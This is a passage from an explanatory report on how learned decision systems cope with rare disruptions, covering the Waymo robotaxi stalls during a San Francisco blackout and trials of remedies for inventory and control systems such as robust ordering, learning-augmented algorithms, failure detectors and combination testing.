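A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday shortly before Christmas. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in the city. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. In uncertain cases, the software sends a request to a remote worker, and the car waits for confirmation that it can go.

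Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post published three days later, states that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) gave this sequence:

- Around noon, the first signals went dark. The cars kept carrying passengers without notable trouble.
- Around 3 pm, Waymo began calling some cars back because its own buildings had lost power.
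- Around 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, and answers took longer. Some cars stood waiting at junctions.
- Around 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.
- The next day, it resumed the service except where the power was still out.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to continue without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers had to move it. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic or congestion from the blackout caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the number caused by dark signals.

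At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, officials described at least three stopped cars that had hindered emergency services. According to a summary by the city's transport planning agency, SFCTA, one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

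The city and the company disagree about the early hours. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency department, testified that problems with the cars began almost immediately. Both accounts could be accurate, since a dispatcher may consider a few stalled cars serious even if the operator of a large fleet does not. They also disagree about what prompted the suspension. Waymo cites worsening conditions, and one of its managers told the hearing that the power company's estimates for restoring service had been too optimistic. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked her to get the cars off the road, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

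### A cautious step that failed in numbers

The cars asked for help, so this was not plain overconfidence. Waiting for a person's answer is sensible for one car at one dark junction, and Waymo says the method had worked in smaller outages. It failed when hundreds of cars had the same reason to ask. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. Even if all of them had been on duty and serving only San Francisco, each would have had about 12 of the 829 cars to help. Requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and each waiting car could block a lane and hold up others behind it, including other Waymo cars.

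Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have stopped the service earlier. Waymo's managers told the city that they had not stopped it at once because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith made a more specific criticism in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a partly speculative piece written soon after the event. He noted that some of the stopped cars were blocking one another. If car A blocks car B, and B blocks car C, answering C's request first achieves nothing because C still cannot move. Staff who handle each request separately may easily answer them in the wrong order. Smith suggests that a system that treats each car as independent will have difficulty clearing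 such a jam. He also argues that stopping in a live traffic lane should not count as a safe fallback.

Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to the remote staff. This now seems less likely. Waymo later attributed the waits to the number of requests in a filing, and most of the stopped cars did receive answers, which would be hard to explain if the connection had failed completely.

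Waymo has since changed how it handles a blackout. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert, so staff can act sooner. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout. In Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a Waymo manager says that cars with this information no longer need to ask for confirmation at dark signals there. Both changes treat the cars as a group with a shared problem, which supports Smith's criticism. Marking a region resembles giving the French forecasting model the lockdown's start date.

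Removing the confirmation also removes a person's check at each junction. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars usually judge dark signals well, but a person may have confirmed some of those crossings. Marking a blackout on the map also addresses only one shared cause, and would not have helped on 4 July 2026, when there was no blackout. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars that day in the Presidio, a park in the north of the city. Some ran out of power and had to wait for a tow.

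### What regulators did next

When the state regulator pressed Waymo for facts at a hearing on 9 January 2026, the company's lawyer argued that even the number of stopped vehicles was a trade secret, because outsiders could use it to work out how heavily Waymo uses its fleet. In the transcript, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), the judge asks twice how a number alone could be confidential. Waymo disclosed the number three weeks later. At the same hearing, a representative of San Francisco's taxi drivers warned that a major earthquake would be much worse than the blackout and doubted that any company could employ enough remote staff to handle one.

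In May, the regulator's staff asked Waymo how it protects passengers during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams, measures to limit disruption and messages to passengers. In August, the staff approved the company's expansion to more of California. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) ruled the objection out of scope because the Department of Motor Vehicles oversees road safety. The approval is therefore not a finding that Waymo has fixed the problem.

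The Department of Motor Vehicles did act against Waymo in November 2026 over a different matter, ordering its cars off California's freeways after incidents in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). After the July jam, the mayor asked the state for standards covering emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) reports a proposal for federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

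### Why incidents are weak evidence of frequency

The public hears about failures that are easy to see. Anyone can film a driverless car stuck at a junction, and a listed company such as Zillow has to report a large loss. If a retailer's ordering system bought far too much in 2020, outsiders probably never knew. Most successes also go unreported, although a firm may publicise one, as Alibaba did with its ordering system for Tmall.

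Uneven reporting can make equal risks look unequal. Suppose 1,000 firms use learned systems and 1,000 use fixed rules, and 5% of each group suffer a large loss in a crisis. If reporters cover half of the losses involving learned systems and a tenth of the others, the public hears of 25 losses in the first group and five in the second, so learned systems look five times as dangerous.

People may also blame AI before anyone knows the cause. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week, and many people suspected AI. The Associated Press found only an indirect link. Organisations were rushing to patch software flaws that AI had discovered, and such patching can cause faults.

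Even when the cause of an incident is known, the record rarely shows what would have happened without the learned system. In San Francisco, the dark traffic signals also caused gridlock among human drivers. A Tesla representative told the January hearing that the blackout had not affected the company's cars, which have a person at the wheel, but gave no figures. Only the French electricity study has a direct comparison, because it tested every method on the same half-hours, including ordinary ones. It is the best controlled of these records, but it measured only forecasts, not decisions.

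## Trials of remedies

Most weeks are ordinary, so a remedy for rare failures must also perform acceptably in normal conditions. Some of the trials described earlier are encouraging. Spending limits and further training made language-model agents steadier in the Beer Game, and grid agents trained against an adversary survived longer under attack without doing worse on ordinary days. Designers can also build a sound ordering rule into the policy, plan for bad demand, limit the harm from a wrong forecast, or hand control to a person or a simpler rule. There is some evidence for each of these, but few of the trials included a disruption.

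### Building the stock rule into the network

The neural network in DeepStock, the system that restocks Tmall, outputs a target stock level instead of an order. An order-up-to formula then subtracts the stock on hand and the goods on order, so the network does not have to learn to account for goods that have not arrived. A second constraint makes the target a weighted sum of short-term and long-term figures for past sales and forecast sales and a constant, and the network sets only the weights.

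The formula makes double ordering less likely but does not rule it out. The network also receives the stock and the supply line as inputs, and Xie and colleagues note that it could in principle learn to undo the subtraction. If it raised its target by one unit for every unit on order, its orders would not depend on how much was already coming.

In an offline test on 5,000 products, an unconstrained network was out of stock on a larger share of days than the version with both constraints, by 10.1 percentage points, even though it held about six more days' worth of stock. With the target formula alone, the gap in stockouts was still 6.0 points. However, the constraints hardly changed the stockout rate under another training method, so part of their benefit came from compensating for weaknesses in the first method.

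Alibaba first used the system on a tenth of its imported products, in July 2024. Compared with the other imports, their stockout rate fell by 0.83% and their stock by 9.5 days of sales. But Alibaba had picked products with serious stock problems, and such products tend to improve anyway. In April 2025 the system took over all imports and 87% of domestic products. Alibaba then simulated its old methods with that month's actual delivery times and found that they would have held about one more day of stock for imports and two more for domestic products, with no clear difference in stockouts. Alibaba estimates that holding less stock saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in financing costs.

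None of these results covers a disruption. Alibaba also compared July and August 2025 with the same months of 2024 and found that imports spent 20% less time in stock, but Xie and colleagues chose those months because they were calm. Alibaba has used the system for all of Tmall's products since October 2025, which is good evidence that it works in ordinary trading.

Alibaba aims to retrain the policy about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data. If a disruption starts just after a retraining, the policy may run for six weeks without having trained on it. Four months after the disruption ends, the training data no longer includes it.

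### Penalising orders that make no sense

In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, a study from Amazon, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) plotted the stock levels that a learned policy encountered in use and found that they clustered in a small region. Outside that region, the policy sometimes placed larger orders when stock was higher. The researchers note that these errors have little or no effect on measured reward, because the policy seldom or never visits those states. An error that halves profit in one week out of 2,500 lowers the average by only 0.02%, so a developer who looks at average reward will not see it.

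Inventory theory describes how the best order should behave even where there are no data. In the case that the researchers studied, the order should fall as stock or the supply line rises, but by no more than one unit for each extra unit. It should also respond more to recent orders than to older ones. During training, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the policy broke one of these rules:

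penalty = λ × (size of the violation)²

Here λ sets how strict the penalty is. If one extra unit in stock makes the policy order 0.5 units more, the violation is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.25λ. A policy that obeys the rules incurs no penalty. In normal conditions, with steady demand, the penalty reduced reward by at most 0.26%.

The researchers then tested the method on real sales from an Ecuadorian grocery chain. They trained policies on about six months of data from 2013, which did not include Christmas, and tested them on data from 2014 to 2017, which included a surge in demand caused by an earthquake in April 2016. For each size of training set, they trained 200 policies with the penalty and 200 without. The table gives their rewards.

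| Products in training | Median without penalty | Average without penalty | Median with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,119 | −4.37 billion | 2,134 |
| 1,000 | 2,198 | −734,987 | 2,200 |
| 10,000 | 2,240 | 2,232 | 2,240 |

The typical policy did well either way. With 1,000 products, one failed policy with a reward of about −147 million would be enough to produce the very low average. In one such failure, the earthquake pushed stock outside the range the policy was trained on, and the policy then ordered more and more while the warehouse filled up. This is a clear case of compounding error, although a reviewer who saw the stock would have stopped the orders.

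It is harder to say how much the penalty helped, because the averages printed for the penalised policies match the medians of the unpenalised ones to the last digit, which is probably a copying error. A chart for 1,000 products is better evidence, and it shows fewer very bad results with the penalty than without. More data also helped a great deal, since with 10,000 products the average was close to the median even without a penalty.

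Maggiar and colleagues considered making the network output a target, as Alibaba does, but judged the design fragile because a small change in the business can make the formula wrong. For goods that spoil, for example, the best order depends on the age of the stock as well as the amount. The penalty is more flexible, but it applies only at stock levels that occur in training, so it cannot guarantee sensible orders at other levels.

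Both designs share a weakness of the order-up-to rule. They order less when goods are on the way, even if a closed port is holding those goods up.

In the same study, a learned policy did well during a disruption in a simpler test where goods arrived at once. The policy, trained on a full year of sales for about 33,000 products, earned 0.6% more than a forecast combined with an order-up-to rule in the 85 weeks before the earthquake. The published averages imply a lead of about 1.2% over the following 71 weeks, which include the earthquake.

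### Ordering for the worst case

Distributionally robust ordering considers a set of possible demand distributions and picks the order quantity with the lowest average cost under the worst of them. Suppose a shop expects demand tomorrow to average 10 units and never exceed 25. Each leftover unit costs $1 and each missed sale costs $3.

If the shop stocks 10 units and demand is exactly 10, it loses nothing. But the worst distribution with an average of 10 is a 60% chance of no demand and a 40% chance of demand for 25. At $1 per unsold unit and $3 per missed sale, the average cost is 0.6 × 10 × $1 + 0.4 × 15 × $3 = $24. If the shop stocks 25, it never misses a sale and has 15 units left over on average, so the average cost is $15 under any distribution with that average. The robust choice is therefore 25, which costs $15 a day more than stocking 10 when demand is steady at 10.

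*Distributionally Robust Dynamic Inventory Control* (Leng, Long and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to stations where drivers of electric vehicles swap empty batteries for charged ones. A station can order charged batteries from a depot for immediate delivery or recharge some of the empty ones itself. The robust policy assumes that average demand in the next period will equal the latest demand, and it allows any demand distribution with that average and a maximum of 25, the station's capacity.

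In simulations with 80 sets of costs, the researchers compared this robust policy with a simple rule that assumes future demand will equal the latest demand. They also tested four policies, each fitted to 48 past observations. The table gives the average cost per period for the robust policy, the simple rule and two of the fitted policies, one that assumes demand depends on demand in the previous period and one that assumes it does not.

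| Change after fitting | Robust policy | Latest-demand rule | Fitted, linked demand | Fitted, independent demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 872.9 | 877.3 | 891.2 | 908.6 |
| Demand more spread out | 892.5 | 897.5 | 909.3 | 933.1 |
| Demand much less spread out | 818.7 | 812.3 | 841.1 | 840.7 |
| Demand independent of the past | 869.8 | 876.4 | 876.4 | 848.9 |

Without a shift, the robust policy cost only 0.5% less than the latest-demand rule. That simple rule achieved about three-quarters of the robust policy's saving over the best fitted policy. Most of the saving therefore came from following recent demand instead of relying on a short history, and planning for the worst case added little.

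When demand became independent of the past, the policy that had always assumed independence went from the most expensive of the six to the cheapest. The robust policy protected against any distribution around the latest demand, but the latest demand was no longer a good guide to the average. Worst-case planning protects a firm only against conditions its designer allowed for. Similarly, training with random line cuts did not prepare grid agents for an adversary.

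The study changed only demand, and the depot always delivered immediately, so the results do not cover a failed supplier or a long lead time. Low cost also does not guarantee good service. When the depot's price rose from 50 to 90 per battery, the robust policy relied more on recharging at the station, and the share of demand it met fell from 97.6% to 64.3%.

### Limiting the cost of a wrong forecast

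A firm can use a forecast and still limit its losses if the forecast is wrong, even without detecting the error. Researchers call such methods algorithms with predictions, and their standard example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $B, but does not know how many days the trip will last. A skier who knew the length would buy on the first day if the trip were longer than B days and rent otherwise.

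*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) describes a rule that Ravi Kumar, Manish Purohit and Zoya Svitkina published in 2018. It has a trust parameter L between 0 and 1, and a lower L means more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is for B days or more, the skier buys on day L × B. If the forecast is shorter, the skier rents and buys only if the trip reaches day B ÷ L. Compared with the best choice in hindsight, the skier pays

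- at most 1 + L times as much if the forecast is right
- at most 1 + 1/L times as much however wrong it is

With L = 0.5, these limits are 1.5 and 3. If skis cost $10, the skier buys them on day 5 when the forecast is for a long trip and on day 20 when it is for a short one. The table works through four trips at this price.

| Forecast | Actual trip | Skier pays | Best in hindsight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
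| Long | 100 days | $14 | $10 | 1.4 |
| Long | 5 days | $14 | $5 | 2.8 |
| Short | 4 days | $4 | $4 | 1.0 |
| Short | 100 days | $29 | $10 | 2.9 |

In the last case, a skier who trusted only the forecast would rent for 100 days and pay $100. In the first case, that skier would buy on day 1 for $10, so the protection adds $4.

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (2024), a later version of the original paper, notes that L = 1 gives the classical rule without forecasts. The skier then always buys on day 10 and never pays more than twice the best price. Setting L = 0.1 gives limits of 1.1 and 11.

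Average results are a poor guide to choosing L. Suppose the forecast is right 95% of the time. The weighted average of the limits for right and wrong forecasts is then almost the same for L = 0.5 (1.575) as for L = 0.1 (1.595). But the limit for a wrong forecast is 3 when L = 0.5 and 11 when L = 0.1. A firm that looked only at the average could easily accept a much worse result when the forecast is wrong.

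*On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) cites a proof that no rule of this kind can lower one limit without raising the other. The paper also gives a limit that rises gradually with the forecast error. With L = 0.5 and skis at $10, a two-day error on a trip of ten days or more gives a ratio of at most 1.9.

*Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) shows that a better rule is still possible for particular forecasts. After a short forecast, the skier can buy on day 10 instead of day 20. This costs nothing extra if the forecast is right and reduces the worst ratio from 2.9 to 1.9.

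A firm faces a similar choice when a supplier stops delivering and no one knows for how long. It can pay extra for emergency deliveries each week or pay a fixed sum to switch suppliers. The guarantee holds even if no one has seen such an outage before, as long as the costs fit the model. Daily ordering fits the model less well, because earlier orders keep arriving and affect later decisions.

*The Nonstationary Newsvendor with (and without) Predictions* (2023) brings the approach closer to stock control. Before each order, a firm receives a forecast of average demand but does not know how accurate it is, and the accuracy can change quickly. The paper measures forecast error over the whole run, so a forecaster that is excellent for 95 weeks and useless for five could still count as fairly accurate.

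### Detecting trouble in time to act

A detector that triggers a fallback has to raise the alarm early enough for the fallback to help. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated robot arm that had learned to pick up and move a box. The arm succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary runs and never dropped the box dangerously. The researchers then ran it 100 times under each of five changed conditions.

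The three detectors the researchers tested all did well on AUROC, the usual measure, averaging about 0.90 at telling changed conditions from ordinary ones. The researchers then set each alarm threshold so that about 1% of ordinary readings would exceed it. They also replayed every run that ended in a dangerous drop to find the last moment at which stopping the arm would have prevented the drop. The detector that caught the most drops in time predicts the result of each movement and measures the prediction's error. The table gives the results for this detector.

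| Change | Dangerous drops in 100 runs | Preventable by stopping | Drops caught in time | Alarms in runs without a drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Heavier box | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Ball instead of box | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

On average, this detector caught 65% of drops in time and raised an alarm in 81% of the runs that needed none. The other two caught 52% and 55%, with false alarm rates of 85% and 84%. The detectors often correctly detected a change, but the arm could often cope with it, and successfully moved the heavier box 82 times out of 100.

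With the moving box, much of the problem was the fallback, which was to stop the arm. Stopping could have prevented only 27 of the 68 drops, even with a perfect detector, and the actual detector caught about 20 in time. Choosing a fallback is even harder for a shop, because placing no orders eventually empties the shelves. A more realistic fallback is an order-up-to rule with a target based on normal weeks, provided that the records of goods on order are correct.

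False alarms are also a problem in systems that make many decisions. Tmall's system typically reviews each of more than a million combinations of product and warehouse every four or seven days, which is at least 140,000 decisions a day. If a detector flagged 1% of ordinary decisions, it would send human buyers about 1,400 false alarms a day. The buyers may stop checking carefully if almost every flagged decision turns out to be fine.

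Later work found that some disturbances are much easier to detect than others. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance in a simulated spacecraft landing. Several detectors reliably caught altered sensor readings and sudden switches in conditions, but delayed readings and changes in what the controls did were still difficult to detect. These resemble a late stock report or a supplier that ships only half of each order, so they matter a great deal in operations.

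One of the eight methods adds up small deviations until the total reaches a threshold. Suppose deliveries normally take four days, the method ignores the first half-day of any delay, and the threshold is 6. If deliveries start taking six days, each one adds 1.5, and the fourth late delivery triggers the alarm. This catches a lasting change that no single delivery would reveal, but it takes time, and in the earlier example of the shop cut off by a road closure, the rule that ignored the supply line ordered 36 of its 52 surplus units in the first three evenings.

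The way researchers test a detector can also make it look better than it is. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a new signal that compared how likely each step was forwards and in reverse. Comparing the two directions added no benefit under strict testing, which matched disturbed readings with normal ones from the same point in a run. A pilot that compared readings within a single run had suggested that part of the method gave a gain about ten times as large as in the main test. Readings can drift during a normal run, so a detector that only tracks time may seem to detect a fault that starts halfway through.

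A system can also switch to a fallback when it predicts danger, rather than when it meets something unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a design that calculates which states a learned controller could reach in the next few moments. If any is unsafe, a separate safety controller takes over. This avoids stopping a robot just because a box is unusual, but like the safety check on Malik's power grid, it needs a reliable model of what happens next.

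### Enough people to answer

Handing control to a person works only if someone is free to take it. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) examines how many remote workers a fleet of driverless cars needs. In one design, a car whose software has low confidence about the road ahead sends several simulations of what might happen next, each to a different worker. Sending more simulations makes the car safer, but one difficult junction then occupies more workers at once. The paper concludes that a remote centre is still far more efficient than a driver in every car.

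When requests arrive in batches, a centre needs more staff even if the total number of requests stays the same. Suppose a centre receives 300 requests an hour and each takes six minutes on average, so 30 people are busy on average. If the requests arrive independently and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, the number of people needed has a standard deviation of about 5.5. A staff of 41, two standard deviations above the average, will usually be enough. If the same requests arrive in batches of 20, the standard deviation is about 18, and a margin of two standard deviations requires 66 people.

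In a citywide disruption, requests for help arrive in one very large batch. Requests from 1,500 machines within a few minutes would create 9,000 minutes of work. A staff of 66 would need more than two hours to finish it. Clearing it in 15 minutes would take 600 people, 570 of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

Few firms would pay for enough spare staff to cover the hours when every machine needs help at once. Borrowing workers from another city helps with a local blackout but not with a fault that affects the whole fleet. A firm can instead answer many requests with one decision. Since its backlog in San Francisco, Waymo has done this by marking blackouts on the map. A firm can also give each machine a fallback that needs no person, and save the staff for cases where that fallback would be dangerous.

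### Testing conditions in combination

Combination testing tries to find failures before a system meets them in use. The engineer lists the conditions that might vary and chooses a small set of tests that covers their combinations. In pairwise testing, every pair of conditions has to appear in all its possible states. For three conditions, four tests are enough instead of eight:

| Test | Late supplier | Closed port | Promotion |
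|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes |

For any two columns, the four tests include both conditions, neither, and each one without the other. The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. Twelve conditions have 4,096 possible combinations, but seven well-chosen tests cover every pair, and 24 can cover every group of three. The main argument for testing small combinations thoroughly comes from Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, who reported in 2004 that the software failures they had studied involved no more than six factors at a time, and usually far fewer.

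These very compact designs suit ordinary software better than learned decision systems. To cover 12 conditions in seven tests, six of the tests must contain an average of eight disruptions each. Any policy would lose money in such a week, and the result would not show which pair caused the loss. Testing each of the 66 pairs separately, and comparing the system with a fixed rule under the same events, is more informative. If results vary as much between runs as they did in Amar's supply-chain games, each pair may need about 18 runs, or 1,188 in total, which is feasible in a simulator.

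Each run also has to continue well past the end of the disruption, because the shop that ignored its supply line had its largest surplus five days after the road reopened.

The image experiments by Mason and colleagues support testing shifts in pairs, but the results of Jeon and colleagues suggest that not every pair needs equal attention. Pairs of similarly severe shifts are a sensible place to start, because a mild shift adds little to a much more severe one.

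Even testing every pair of events misses many conditions. None of the four tests in the table combines a late supplier, a closed port and a promotion. Timing matters too, because a surge in demand two days before a supplier fails affects a shop differently from one two days after. If the second event can start anywhere from three days before the first to three days after it, the 66 pairs become 462 cases, even without varying how severe each event is. The tests also reproduce the simulator's mistakes and cannot include a condition that nobody thought to list.

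Combination testing adds no overhead while the system runs, but testers have to repeat it after each retraining because, due to underspecification, results for the old policy may not carry over to the new one. For a system retrained every six weeks, as Tmall's is, that means testing about eight times a year.
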